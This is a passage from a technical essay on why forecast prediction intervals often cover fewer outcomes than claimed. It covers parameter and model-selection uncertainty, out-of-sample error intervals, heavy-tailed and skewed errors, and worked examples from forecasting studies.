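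Most of the loss in coverage comes from estimating the spread. Coverage would be about 94% if the shop had to estimate only the level, and about 92% if it had to estimate only the spread. Overestimates of the spread don't fully offset underestimates. With the level known, an s that is 25% too low cuts coverage from 95% to 86%, while an s that is 25% too high raises it only to 99%.

The correction replaces 1.96 with the matching point of the t-distribution, 2.262, and multiplies it by √1.1 to allow for uncertainty in the level. The result is 2.37, which multiplied by 12 gives the shop's earlier figure of ±28.5 units. The same calculation for other record lengths shows how quickly the problem shrinks as the record gets longer.

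| Observations | Coverage of ±1.96s | Multiplier that gives 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85.2% | 3.04 |
| 10 | 90.5% | 2.37 |
| 20 | 92.9% | 2.14 |
| 50 | 94.2% | 2.03 |
| 100 | 94.6% | 1.99 |

These coverage rates are averages over many possible sets of observations. A shop whose ten weeks were unusually calm would get coverage below 90.5%, and it could not detect this from those weeks alone.

Chatfield notes that the effect of parameter uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/n. He thinks it can matter below about 50 observations, especially when a model has many parameters and the horizon is long, because an error in a trend grows with every step. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* gives an example with 50 simulated values from a random walk with drift, forecast 40 steps ahead by two functions from the same software package. One function treats the estimated drift as exact and the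 other allows for its uncertainty. By the earlier formula for a random walk with drift, allowing for this uncertainty widens the interval by only 1% at one step but by about a third at 40 steps. Without that allowance, a 95% interval at 40 steps would have roughly 85% coverage.

Such formulas exist only for a few simple models. In most software, the interval for a time series model accounts only for the random error term.

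### Picking the model that fits best

The t-distribution allows for estimating a model's parameters, but it assumes that the forecaster chose the model before seeing the data. That is rare.

Suppose the shop tries to improve on the fixed level by testing 20 explanatory variables one at a time, such as rainfall and a competitor's prices, and keeps the one that fits best, but none of them is related to sales. With ten weeks of normal data, the best of 20 independent candidates will typically seem to explain about 45% of the variation. The residual standard deviation falls from 12 to about 9.5, even after the shop divides the sum of squared residuals by eight to allow for two coefficients. The forecasts get worse, though, because the chosen variable changes the forecast without affecting sales. If the true standard deviation of sales is 12, the typical forecast error rises from 12.6 to about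 15, although the smaller residuals would lead the shop to conclude that its forecasts had improved.

Chatfield, borrowing a term from Picard and Cook, calls this effect the optimism principle. A model chosen by searching over the data will seem to fit better than it really does. In his example, he and Faraway fitted neural networks to a well-known series of airline passenger numbers, and the standard deviation of one-step errors was typically about twice as large in the test data as in the training data. The ratio was larger still for the more complicated networks, which fitted the training data better and forecast worse. If the errors were normal, a ratio of two would reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to 67%. This result comes from one series and one flexible type of model, so it is no guide to how large the effect would be for a simple average.

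*Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (freerangestats.info, 2016) uses a simulation to separate the loss of coverage from choosing a model from the loss due to estimating its parameters. The simulation generated 10,000 series of 100 observations from an ARIMA process, in which each value depends on recent values and recent errors. Three whole numbers make up an ARIMA model's order: how many past values it uses, how many past errors it uses, and how many times the series is replaced by its changes before fitting. Two programs fitted each series on its first 90 observations and forecast the last ten. The first was given the correct order and estimated only the coefficients. Its 80% and 95% intervals had coverage slightly below those levels. The second also selected the order from the data, and its coverage was noticeably lower and fell further as the horizon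 grew.

Even the second program had an easy task, since the family it searched included the true model. With real series, the candidates may not include the true model, and their forecasts can differ widely. Chatfield describes a case in which Draper studied ten econometric models that forecast the 1990 price of oil from data up to 1980. The point forecasts and intervals often differed widely, and none of the ten intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that uncertainty about the future within the selected model, the only part forecasters normally report, made up only about 20% of the total variance. An interval based on that part alone is about 45% (√0.2) as wide as it should be.

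One response is to combine models instead of choosing one. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations*, cite a finding by Petropoulos, Hyndman and Bergmeir that dealing with model uncertainty alone significantly improved performance. Their own method uses a series' features to predict how well each of eight forecasting models will do on it, drops the weak ones, and averages the interval limits of the rest. On yearly, quarterly and monthly series, the combined intervals had better interval scores than any single model's. Weighting all eight models by their predicted performance helped, as did a plain average of only the selected models, but a plain average of all eight generally did not.

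### How large the shortfall is on real data

*Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* makes the most direct comparison, using 1,001 series from the forecasting competition that also supplied Gardner's 111. During model fitting, the share of observations outside the intervals was close to the theoretical share. In forecasting it was much higher, and this held for the great majority of series, horizons and methods. Makridakis and Winkler (1989), in *Sampling Distributions of Post-Sample Forecasting Errors*, compared the distributions of fitting and forecasting errors and found the differences "quite large and somewhat variable". This variability makes it hard to correct the intervals by multiplying every residual standard deviation by the same factor.

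The best-known figures concern exponential smoothing. *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2000) gave each of a wide range of smoothing methods an underlying statistical model, which provided a formula for the intervals. The 2002 journal version tested these intervals on held-out observations. According to R-bloggers, the nominal 95% intervals contained between 71% and 87% of those observations. If the errors were normal and the forecasts unbiased, the true standard deviations were between 1.3 and 1.85 times the estimated ones.

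Parameter uncertainty alone cannot explain shortfalls of this size unless the series are very short. Gardner's results by length of series support this. In the 17 series with fewer than 20 fitted observations, normal 95% intervals contained only 57.3% of later values. Coverage was 80.0% with 20 to 29 observations and 79.8% in the 43 series with more than 60. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the long series, because most of them were monthly, and he forecast monthly series up to 18 steps ahead but annual series only six. But if estimation error were the main cause, coverage should have kept rising towards 95% as the series got longer.

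Coverage also fell as the horizon lengthened, from 88.3% at one step to 72.1% at six, although Gardner estimated a separate variance for each horizon from the fitting data.

He also points to changes in the series themselves. One quarterly series reversed its trend shortly after the fitting period ended, and only three of its last eight observations fell inside the normal intervals. Adjusting the degrees of freedom more carefully would not have helped. A larger spread, estimated from errors across similar reversals, might have helped if the fitting data had included any.

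Results from later collections of data are more mixed. Ellis (2016), in *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts*, tested intervals on three sets of competition data. For exponential smoothing, coverage was close to or above the nominal level on all the seasonal tourism series. In the M3 competition, a successor to the one Gardner used, this was true only of monthly series, and in the original competition it was true of none. Coverage was generally more accurate for data recorded more often within the year.

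The M4 competition asked entrants for 95% intervals as well as point forecasts on 100,000 series. According to *The M4 Competition* (2018), the two entries with the most accurate point forecasts had "an amazing success" in getting the intervals right. Wang and colleagues report that the second of these averaged the 95% limits of three simple methods, two of which repeat an earlier observation, and did not use the residuals of its own sophisticated forecasting model to set the width. This probably worked partly because simple methods tend to have larger residuals.

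### Simulated forecasts from the wrong model

On real data, several causes act at once and nobody knows the true model. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, avoided this by simulating series from known processes and then forecasting them with models that were wrong in known ways. The errors were normal throughout this experiment, so their shape could not be at fault. (A separate experiment varied the shape.)

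They generated 1,000 series of 120 observations, fitted a forecasting model to each, and issued intervals for one to ten steps ahead. For each series, they then simulated 1,000 continuations, counted how many landed inside the intervals, and averaged the coverage across all the series. They tested 80% and 95% intervals but reported mainly the 80% results, saying the 95% results were similar.

Several of the experiments used the process

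yₜ = 0.85yₜ₋₁ + uₜ

in which each value equals 85% of the previous one plus a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The series wanders but always drifts back towards zero. An autoregressive model of order 1, or AR(1), is the correct model here: it forecasts each value from the one before. The table gives the coverage of 80% intervals of two kinds. "Formula" is the usual Gaussian residual interval, with a spread calculated from the fitted model's residuals. "Past errors" is a repair described below.

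| Process | Forecasting model | Formula, 1 step | Formula, 10 steps | Past errors, 1 step | Past errors, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | AR(1), correct | 79% | 74% | 79% | 74% |
| AR(1) | AR(3), two needless terms | 78% | 74% | 79% | 75% |
| AR(1) | AR(1) with every forecast 1 too high | 59% | 69% | 79% | 75% |
| AR(1) | Random walk | 80% | 92% | 80% | 77% |
| Random walk | AR(1) | 78% | 67% | 79% | 73% |

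Even the correct model loses six percentage points of coverage at ten steps ahead. Lee and Scholtes trace this to the estimated coefficient, which tends to be below 0.85 in short records. The formula then understates how long past errors persist, and therefore how far the series can drift.

The biased forecasts reduced coverage most at one step, and a hand calculation confirms the size of the effect. The interval extends 1.282 either side of a forecast that is 1 too high, so it runs from 0.282 below the correct forecast to 2.282 above it. A standard normal error falls in that range with probability 0.9887 − 0.3891 = 0.5996. The simulation gave 59.45%, and estimating the parameters accounts for the small difference. About 39% of outcomes would fall below the interval and 1% above it, so anyone recording the direction of the misses would notice the bias almost at once. At ten steps the errors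 have a larger spread, so a bias of 1 is relatively smaller and coverage rises to 69%.

Residuals would not reveal this bias, because the fitted model was sound and Lee and Scholtes added the 1 to its forecasts afterwards, much as a sales manager might round every forecast up.

The last two rows of the table concern whether shocks are permanent. The forecast variance of an AR(1) levels off as the horizon grows, unlike that of a random walk. Suppose the series is a random walk, with a true coefficient of 1, but the fitted coefficient is 0.95. The formula then gives a standard deviation of 2.57 at ten steps, when the true value is √10 = 3.16. That alone would reduce the coverage of an 80% interval to 70%, and the forecast is also slightly off because the model pulls it back towards a mean that doesn't exist. The simulated coverage was 67%.

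Overestimating the spread makes intervals too wide. If a forecaster treats the AR(1) series as a random walk, the one-step errors have a standard deviation of 1.04, which the square-root rule scales to 3.29 at ten steps. The actual ten-step errors have a standard deviation of only 2.41, because the series keeps returning to its mean. Intervals 37% too wide should cover 92% of outcomes, and they did. An error in the model can therefore raise coverage as well as lower it, though much of the literature gives a different impression.

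Neither mistake changes one-step coverage by more than about two percentage points, so a forecaster who tested only one-step intervals would approve both models and then be badly wrong about the longer horizons.

Such mistakes are easy to make with 120 observations. Lee and Scholtes applied a standard test for a random walk to their AR(1) series, and it failed to rule one out in about 70% of cases. A common criterion for choosing the number of autoregressive terms selected the correct number 72% of the time for the AR(1) and 53% of the time for a process with three terms. The second kind of mistake matters much less, since two needless terms had almost no effect on coverage.

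### Estimating the spread from out-of-sample errors

The repair is to stop using residuals and instead measure the errors the method makes on data it has not seen.

1. Choose a window length w, such as 30 observations. Fit the model to the first w observations and forecast h steps ahead.
2. Subtract the forecast from the observation that followed, and store the error.
3. Move the window forward one period, dropping the oldest observation and adding a new one, and repeat until the data run out.
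4. Calculate the mean mₕ and the standard deviation sₕ of the stored errors for that horizon.

The interval is then

forecast + mₕ ± z × sₕ

The procedure estimates sₕ directly from errors at horizon h, so it uses no formula for how the spread grows. It doesn't need to assume that the model is right, because out-of-sample errors include the error in the choice of model as well as random variation and error in the parameters.

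Adding the mean error to the forecast corrects for bias. When forecasts are 1 too high, the mean error is close to −1, so adding it moves the interval down by about 1. In the simulation, this raised one-step coverage from 59% to 79%. Shifting the interval is better than widening it to absorb the bias. Leaving the centre alone and using the typical size of the errors around zero, √(1² + 1²) = 1.41, would also give about 79% coverage, but the interval would be 41% wider and almost every miss would be below it.

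At ten steps, the repaired intervals covered 73% to 77% of outcomes for the wrong models in the table, compared with 67% to 92% for the formula. Their coverage depends less on the choice of model, but they are still a little too narrow. With 120 observations and a window of 30, there are n − h − w + 1 = 81 stored errors at this horizon. These overlap heavily, like the errors of the shop's four-week forecasts, so they carry only as much information as a far smaller number of independent errors. When the model is correct, the repair brings no improvement at ten steps.

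Lee and Scholtes recommend at least about 120 observations for horizons of up to ten steps. That is ten years of monthly data, or over two years of the shop's weekly sales. A longer window gives better forecasts but leaves fewer errors for estimating their spread. With 120 observations, windows of 20 to 30 worked well.

They also insist on a window of fixed length. If the fitting sample kept growing, later errors would come from a model fitted to much more data than earlier ones. In the fixed-level model, the error variance would fall from 1.10σ² with ten weeks of data to 1.01σ² with 100, and the pooled standard deviation would match neither. With a fixed window, every stored error contains the same amount of parameter uncertainty as the current forecast, provided that forecast is also made from the latest w observations. However, older data no longer help to fit the model.

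For a model as simple as the shop's, a growing sample would do little harm. The early errors are slightly larger than the error to expect from today's forecast, so the interval would be a little too wide. The problem is more serious for models with many parameters, whose early errors can be much larger than their late ones.

The method's guarantee also requires a stationary series, one whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. Lee and Scholtes advise removing seasonal patterns and trends first. Even then, the interval is right only on average, because sₕ pools calm and turbulent periods.

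They tried the method on nine monthly exchange rates against the US dollar, adjusted for inflation. Economists have long disagreed about whether such rates return to a stable level, so both an AR(1) and a random walk are defensible models. For one-step-ahead AR(1) forecasts, the two kinds of interval performed similarly. Coverage of 80% intervals ranged from 76% to 83% across countries with the formula and from 78% to 84% with past errors. At longer horizons, the formula's coverage depended heavily on the model and the country, and its intervals could be much too narrow with the AR(1). The intervals from past errors kept reasonable coverage under either model.

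*Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths* reports less favourable results. It compares 95% intervals for deaths in 23 countries, using data from 2016 to 2018 that were not used for training or calibration. The model-based intervals covered 93% of outcomes over the whole year, while two versions built from past errors covered 91% and 86%. Past forecast errors are a better guide than residuals to a method's future errors, but they are still a sample from earlier years.

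## When errors are heavy-tailed or skewed

A Gaussian residual interval can have the wrong coverage even when its standard deviation is right, because multipliers such as 1.282 and 1.960 come from the normal distribution, which many forecast errors do not follow. A delivery firm's forecasts may be close on most days and far off on a few, and a forecast of insurance claims can be too low by much more than it can be too high.

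Heavy tails make Gaussian intervals too narrow at very high nominal levels. But the large errors also raise the standard deviation, which widens the interval at every level, so 50% and 80% intervals contain too many outcomes. The two effects cancel at some level in between. For many heavy-tailed distributions that level is close to 95%, so a test there can miss the fault.

### Heavy tails with the correct standard deviation

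Student's t-distribution, which appeared earlier as a correction for estimating the spread from a few observations, is also a convenient model for the errors themselves, however long the record. Its tails get heavier as its degrees of freedom, ν, decrease, and for large ν it is almost normal.

With ν = 3, the t-distribution has a standard deviation of √3. Dividing by √3 gives errors with a standard deviation of exactly 1, so a forecaster who claims a standard deviation of 1 has the spread right. The density of these errors at x is

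f(x) = 2 / [π(1 + x²)²]

The coverage of an interval from −z to z is the area under this curve between those limits. The derivative of x/(1 + x²) + arctan x is 2/(1 + x²)², so the area is

coverage = (2/π) × [z/(1 + z²) + arctan z]

with the angle in radians. For a nominal level of 95%, z is 1.96, the two terms in the brackets are 0.405 and 1.099, and the coverage is 95.7%. The table also gives results for the milder case of 5 degrees of freedom.

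| Nominal level | Coverage, ν = 3 | Coverage, ν = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.3% | 57.6% |
| 80% | 88.7% | 84.1% |
| 90% | 93.5% | 91.3% |
| 95% | 95.7% | 94.7% |
| 99% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| 99.9% | 98.9% | 99.2% |

With ν = 3, the 99% interval misses twice as often as it should and the 99.9% interval more than ten times as often, while the 50% interval misses only a third of the time instead of half. Intervals miss too often at nominal levels above about 96.4% and too rarely below that.

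This happens because a few large errors contribute much of the variance. With ν = 3, the 4.3% of errors outside the 95% interval account for 56% of the variance, compared with 28% for the 5% outside in a normal distribution. The other errors are therefore much smaller relative to the standard deviation, so half of all errors lie within 0.44 standard deviations of zero, compared with 0.67 for a normal distribution.

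The number of forecasts a test needs to detect the fault also depends on the nominal level. By the earlier power calculation, an 80% chance of rejecting the Gaussian interval when ν = 3 requires about 63 independent forecasts at the 50% level, 146 at the 80% level, 6,500 at the 95% level, and 800 at the 99% level.

### Coverage at 95% and at other levels on real data

Pernot (2024), in *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty*, calculated how the coverage of ±1.96 standard deviations depends on the degrees of freedom of a Student's t distribution. Coverage stays within half a percentage point of 95% when the degrees of freedom exceed about 3, though at exactly 3 the difference is 0.7 points. Coverage is not this stable for intervals of ±1 or ±3 standard deviations.

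He then examined 33 published datasets in which a machine-learning model had predicted properties of materials and attached an uncertainty to each prediction. In all but two, a t-distribution fitted the standardized errors (each error divided by its claimed standard deviation) very well, and several had very heavy tails. Intervals of one standard deviation, which should contain about two thirds of outcomes, contained too many in all 33 datasets. He could test 95% intervals on only 23 datasets, because the other ten, the worst cases, had tails too heavy for the 1.96 rule to be reliable. Of the 23, 18 passed and five had slightly too much coverage, never more than 97%.

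Pernot treats the stability at 95% as an advantage because it lets him check the spread of the errors without knowing the shape of their distribution. For the same reason, passing the test at 95% is very weak evidence that the errors are normal.

Value-at-risk limits show the difference between the 95% and 99% levels more directly. Hendricks (1996), in *Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models Using Historical Data*, applied twelve methods to 1,000 randomly chosen portfolios of eight currencies, using daily data from 1983 to 1994. Eight methods set the limit by multiplying an estimated standard deviation by a normal quantile, and the other four took it from the percentiles of past results.

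At 95%, nearly all the methods had about the right coverage, and several of the Gaussian ones had slightly too much. At 99%, every method but one fell short, with average coverage between 98.2% and 98.8%. The exception used the percentiles of the previous 1,250 days.

Hendricks also calculated how much larger each limit would have to be to reach its nominal level. The 95% limits needed almost no change, but most of the 99% limits had to be 10% to 15% larger. If the errors had been normal, an increase of about 8% would have raised coverage from 98.4% to 99%.

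The losses beyond the limits were also larger than a normal distribution predicts. For most methods, the worst 1% of results exceeded the 99% limit by 30% to 40% on average, compared with about 15% under a normal distribution. The largest loss in the twelve years was typically about 2.5 times the 99% limit, or 5.8 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, a loss that large would occur about once in 300 million days.

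The 1,000 portfolios provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent tests would, because they all contain the same eight currencies over the same years, and Hendricks warns against calculating standard errors from them. Some of the large losses may also come from days when the whole market was more volatile, since volatility that changes over time produces heavy tails.

### Turning coverage into a width factor

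Comparing coverage errors in percentage points across nominal levels is misleading, because the same error in width changes coverage by a different amount at each level. A more useful measure is the factor by which the intervals would be too wide or too narrow if the errors were normal:

width factor = (normal multiplier for the observed coverage) ÷ (normal multiplier for the nominal level)

The 90% intervals for the Hong Kong case forecasts had 79% coverage, so the factor is 1.254/1.645 = 0.76, the reciprocal of the earlier ratio of true to claimed standard deviation. The intervals were about three quarters as wide as they should have been.

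Testing coverage at several levels can distinguish a wrong spread from a wrong shape, but testing at one level can't, because it gives only one factor. The table compares the t-distributed errors with normal errors whose standard deviation the forecaster has overestimated by 10%.

| Nominal level | Coverage, t errors, ν = 3 | Width factor | Coverage, normal errors, spread 10% too large | Width factor |
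|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.3% | 1.45 | 54.2% | 1.10 |
| 80% | 88.7% | 1.24 | 84.1% | 1.10 |
| 95% | 95.7% | 1.03 | 96.9% | 1.10 |
| 99% | 97.9% | 0.90 | 99.5% | 1.10 |

If the factor is roughly the same at every level, the spread is wrong, and dividing the standard deviation by the factor corrects all the intervals. If the factor falls as the level rises, the errors have heavier tails than the normal distribution, and no single standard deviation will correct every interval. For example, dividing by 1.45 would correct the 50% interval but make the 99% interval much too narrow.

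The factors have sampling error. With 200 independent forecasts and roughly correct intervals, the standard error is about 0.08 at the 50% level, 0.06 at 80%, 0.07 at 95% and 0.09 at 99%. A fall from 1.45 to 1.03 would be easy to detect. With ν = 5, the factor falls only from 1.19 at 50% to 0.99 at 95%, and this drop of 0.20 is about twice the standard error of the difference.

### Ambulance calls in England and Wales

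Monks, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting the daily demand for emergency medical ambulances in England and Wales*, forecast the daily number of calls that led to an ambulance being sent, up to 84 days ahead. Their chosen method averaged the forecasts from a regression and from Prophet, a curve-fitting program from Facebook. They did not build the intervals with the simple residual recipe, but the width factor can be calculated from the coverage figures alone.

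For seven regions in the South West of England, the 80% intervals contained 84.7% of outcomes and the 95% intervals contained 96.5%. The width factors are similar, at 1.12 and 1.08. With Gaussian errors, a single factor of 1.10 would give 84.1% and 96.9% coverage, about half a point from the observed coverage at each level. The drop in excess coverage from 4.7 to 1.5 percentage points therefore need not indicate heavy tails.

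Monks and colleagues also report coverage at other levels for each region. Averaging the seven regions gives these results.

| Nominal level | Average coverage | Width factor |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65.7% | 1.13 |
| 70% | 76.0% | 1.13 |
| 80% | 84.7% | 1.11 |
| 90% | 92.7% | 1.09 |
| 95% | 96.5% | 1.08 |

The factor falls by only 0.05 between 60% and 95%, whereas it would fall by about 0.36 if the errors were t-distributed with ν = 3. The intervals were mainly too wide, by roughly a tenth.

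The results from other ambulance services agree. In 13 regions of London, Yorkshire and Wales, coverage was 83.3% at the 80% level and 96.5% at the 95% level. For Gaussian errors, both figures imply intervals about 1.08 times as wide as they should be. If future intervals were too wide by the same factor, making them about 7% narrower would bring coverage close to the nominal level in both cases.

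The confidence ranges that Monks and colleagues give for these figures are mostly very narrow, often less than a percentage point either way. They probably understate the uncertainty, because each region's test used 41 heavily overlapping forecasts, which started a week apart and ran for up to 84 days, and all the outcomes came from 2019. The small fall in the South West factors could easily be due to chance. Results also differ between regions. Somerset's 95% intervals had 95.0% coverage, while Dorset's intervals were too wide at every level, with factors between 1.14 and 1.26.

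### Skewed errors and one-sided misses

Skewed errors can produce the right total number of misses with nearly all of them on one side. For example, a forecaster's errors might follow an exponential distribution, which describes the waiting time until a random event, with a standard deviation of 1 and shifted to average zero. These errors can't fall below −1 but have no upper limit. The forecaster knows the standard deviation and uses normal multipliers to build the intervals.

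| Nominal level | Coverage | Misses below | Misses above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53.5% | 27.8% | 18.7% |
| 80% | 89.8% | 0% | 10.2% |
| 95% | 94.8% | 0% | 5.2% |
| 99% | 97.2% | 0% | 2.8% |

For a 95% interval, a test of total coverage would almost never detect a problem. But a shop that stocks up to the interval's upper limit would run out in 5.2% of weeks, not the 2.5% it expects. The interval with 2.5% of errors beyond each end runs from −0.97 to +2.69, whereas the Gaussian one runs from −1.96 to +1.96. The correct interval is slightly narrower overall, so widening the Gaussian interval is the wrong repair.

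Counting the misses on each side separately detects the fault sooner. If misses were equally likely on either side, six consecutive misses would all fall on the same side about 3% of the time. The 95% intervals would take about 115 forecasts to produce six misses, and the 80% intervals would take about 60.

A biased forecast also causes one-sided misses, so the forecaster needs to check the inner intervals as well to distinguish bias from skew. If the errors are symmetric but the forecasts are too low, more misses fall above the interval than below it at every level. With right-skewed errors and an unbiased forecast, most misses of the 50% interval fall below it, because small negative errors are common, while the misses of the 95% interval fall above it.

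Lee and Scholtes varied the shape of the errors in their simulation, using this exponential distribution and a mixture in which 90% of errors came from a normal distribution centred on −1 and 10% from one centred on +9. The forecasting model was correct in every case. The table gives the coverage of 80% Gaussian residual intervals for their AR(1) process.

| Distribution of errors | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
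|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79% | 77% | 75% | 74% |
| Exponential | 89% | 81% | 78% | 76% |
| Mixture | 90% | 82% | 82% | 77% |

One step ahead, the results agree with direct calculation, which gives 89.8% for the exponential errors and 89.9% for the mixture. Coverage was 88% to 90% across all three processes in the experiment. Estimating the standard deviation from out-of-sample errors helped only a little, reducing coverage to 86–88%. Intervals built from quantiles of the past errors, with no normal multiplier, covered 77% to 78%. These were slightly too narrow, but their coverage approached 80% as the series got longer. The Gaussian intervals' coverage did not approach 80%, because a longer series improves the estimate of the spread but does not correct the multiplier.

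The excess coverage shrinks at longer horizons because the error several steps ahead combines several shocks, and a sum of independent shocks is closer to normal than any one of them. How far it shrinks depends on the process. In one process, shocks faded within about two steps, so few of them contributed to the ten-step error, and coverage with exponential errors was still 85% at ten steps. In the AR(1) process, the figures are near 80% at five steps partly because error in the estimated coefficient lowers coverage, offsetting the increase from the shape of the errors.

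For the mixture, whether coverage is too high or too low depends on the nominal level. The standard deviation is √10, or 3.16, so the 80% interval extends 4.05 either side of the forecast. It includes nearly all of the main group of errors and none of the group around +9, so its coverage is 90%, ten points too high. The 95% interval extends 6.20 either side, but the extra width falls in the gap between the groups, so its coverage is also 90%, now five points too low. Lee and Scholtes describe their 95% results as qualitatively similar to those at 80%, but for one-step forecasts with these errors, coverage must be too high at 80% and too low at 95%.

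### Taking logarithms

Right skew is common in quantities that cannot fall below zero. Chatfield notes that it is especially common in annual economic variables that grow steadily, where the percentage change matters more than the absolute change. He also reports that Williams and Goodman found that errors in forecasts of the number of business telephone lines in service were closer to a gamma distribution, which is right-skewed, than to a normal one.

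The usual remedy is to fit the model to the logarithms of the data, calculate the interval on that scale, and convert its limits back. Suppose the logarithms of a second shop's weekly sales are normally distributed around the logarithm of 200, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The 95% interval for the logarithm extends 1.96 × 0.3 = 0.588 on either side. To convert the limits back, we divide and multiply 200 by e^0.588, or about 1.80. The resulting interval runs from 111 to 360, which is 89 units below 200 and 160 above.

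Without the logarithms, the shop would use a mean of 209 and a standard deviation of 64, and its 95% interval would run from 83 to 335. This interval would cover 95.5% of weeks, but 4.3% would fall above it and only 0.2% below.

The converted interval keeps its 95% probability because sales are inside it exactly when their logarithm is inside the original one. The converted point forecast of 200 is the median of the shop's sales. The average is 209, because the high weeks are further from 200 than the low ones. Chatfield says that a correction for this exists but that forecasters rarely use it.

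Logarithms don't work for weeks with zero sales, and they don't remove heavy tails on both sides. If the errors were already symmetric, taking logarithms would skew them to the left. To check whether the transformation helped, the forecaster can count the misses on each side again, using data that was not used to choose it.

### Why a few outliers make the spread unreliable

Suppose the first shop now has 50 weeks of data. In 49 of them, sales vary around 200 with a standard deviation of 12. In the remaining week, a company places a bulk order that takes sales to 300. That one week raises the standard deviation to about 18.5.

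The 50% interval would then contain about 70% of ordinary weeks, and the 95% interval more than 99% of them. Another bulk order of the same size would still fall far outside even the 99.9% interval, which extends about 61 units on either side of the forecast. If the shop used only the latest 50 weeks, the standard deviation would fall back to 12 when the bulk order dropped out of the window, even though the shop's customers had not changed.

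This instability persists in longer records. For independent errors, the relative standard error of an estimated standard deviation is approximately

√((κ − 1)/4n)

where n is the number of errors and κ, the kurtosis, is the average fourth power of the errors after dividing them by their standard deviation. Fourth powers make κ extremely sensitive to large errors. It is 3 for a normal distribution and 9 for a t-distribution with ν = 5. With 100 errors, the standard error is therefore 7% in the normal case and 14% in the heavy-tailed one, and it would take 400 heavy-tailed errors to get back to 7%. At ν = 4 or below, κ is infinite and the formula no longer applies.

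Such heavy tails occur in practice. Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, fitted t-distributions to the errors in nine sets of machine-learning predictions of chemical and physical properties. In six of the nine, the best fit had fewer than 3 degrees of freedom. In two of those six it had fewer than 2, where the theoretical standard deviation is infinite and the estimate does not converge, however much data the forecaster collects. When Pernot divided each error by its stated uncertainty, only two of the nine sets remained below 3, so part of the heaviness probably came from pooling errors with different spreads.

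A coverage count is less sensitive to outliers than a check that the squared standardized errors average 1, because each miss counts once, however far the outcome falls outside its interval. Of the 33 materials datasets, Pernot could test the coverage of 95% intervals in 23, but he considered the check on squared errors reliable in only 17.

Deleting the outliers before calculating the standard deviation works well for the narrow intervals but not for a 99% interval. If the shop did this and bulk orders continued to arrive in one week in 50, coverage would be about 49% at the 50% level, 93% at 95% and 97% at 99%. The shortfall would be larger if large orders were more frequent. An outlier caused by a typing error should be deleted, because it will not affect future sales. Chatfield warns that an outlier close to the time of the forecast can have a disproportionate effect on both the point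 forecast and the interval.

### Replacing the normal multiplier with a Student-t multiplier

If the errors are symmetric but heavy-tailed, Chatfield suggests taking the multiplier from a theoretical distribution with heavier tails, or from the residuals themselves. The t-distribution is the usual theoretical choice. Since its standard deviation is √(ν/(ν − 2)) and not 1, the forecaster has to rescale its quantile before applying it to s:

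multiplier = t quantile × √((ν − 2)/ν)

This gives the following multipliers.

| Nominal level | Normal | t, ν = 5 | t, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 1.28 | 1.14 | 0.95 |
| 95% | 1.96 | 1.99 | 1.84 |
| 99% | 2.58 | 3.12 | 3.37 |

Using the rescaled t quantile narrows the 50% and 80% intervals, widens the 99% interval, and changes the 95% interval little. Forgetting to rescale is an easy mistake, and with ν = 3 it makes every interval 73% too wide. The earlier correction for a short record used the t quantile without rescaling because it assumed normal errors and allowed for uncertainty in s.

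Hendricks estimated that a t-distribution with 4 to 6 degrees of freedom would provide the 10% to 15% increase his 99% limits needed, but he warned that it would substantially overstate the 95% limits. This is true if a bank multiplies both limits by the same factor, such as 1.12. However, a rescaled t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom raises a one-sided 99% limit by 12% and lowers a one-sided 95% limit by about 5%.

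The forecaster still has to choose ν. This choice depends most on rare large errors, and a short record contains few of them. Pernot notes that the best-fitting value may also depend on the fitting method. But a rough choice can help. If the true value is 3, using 5 instead of assuming Gaussian errors raises coverage of the 99% interval from 97.9% to 98.8% and lowers coverage of the 50% interval from 67.3% to about 60%. Estimating ν and the scale of the distribution together by maximum likelihood also reduces the influence of outliers compared with calculating s first.

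### Reporting 50% intervals instead

Granger (1996), in *Can We Improve the Perceived Quality of Economic Forecasts?*, recommended using 50% intervals instead of 95% ones. Chatfield explains that 50% intervals are better calibrated when there are outliers or when the model's assumptions fail. The middle half of a distribution is easier to estimate than its tails because it contains far more data.

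For Gaussian residual intervals, though, the advice can make calibration worse. With t-distributed errors and ν = 3, the 50% interval has 67.3% coverage, the largest error of any level in the earlier table, while the 95% interval's coverage is within one percentage point of 95%. Outliers still widen the 50% interval because they inflate the standard deviation that sets its width. The narrower interval also has no clear advantage when the errors are normal but the claimed standard deviation is too small. A true standard deviation 1.5 times the claimed one lowers the coverage of both the 50% and the 95% interval by about 15 points.

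Granger's advice works much better if the forecaster sets the limits at the quartiles of past errors, with a quarter of those errors below the interval and a quarter above. In the shop's 50 weeks, the limits would then be the same whether the bulk order was for 100 units or 1,000.

Chatfield himself objects to 50% intervals on grounds of usefulness, because the outcome is as likely to fall outside the interval as inside. A shop deciding how much spare stock to hold, for example, needs to know about unusually busy weeks. His compromise of 90%, or perhaps 80%, is more useful. For heavy-tailed errors, 90% is also the safer of the two with a normal multiplier, giving 93.5% coverage for ν = 3 and 91.3% for ν = 5.

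Forecasters who publish only a 95% interval can still calculate a 50% interval to test their method. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the spread should be 1.5 times larger, they need about 29 independent forecasts at the 95% level and 81 at the 50% level. For the heavy-tailed errors with ν = 3, testing at the 50% level takes about a hundredth as many forecasts as testing at the 95% level.

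## When the spread of errors changes over time

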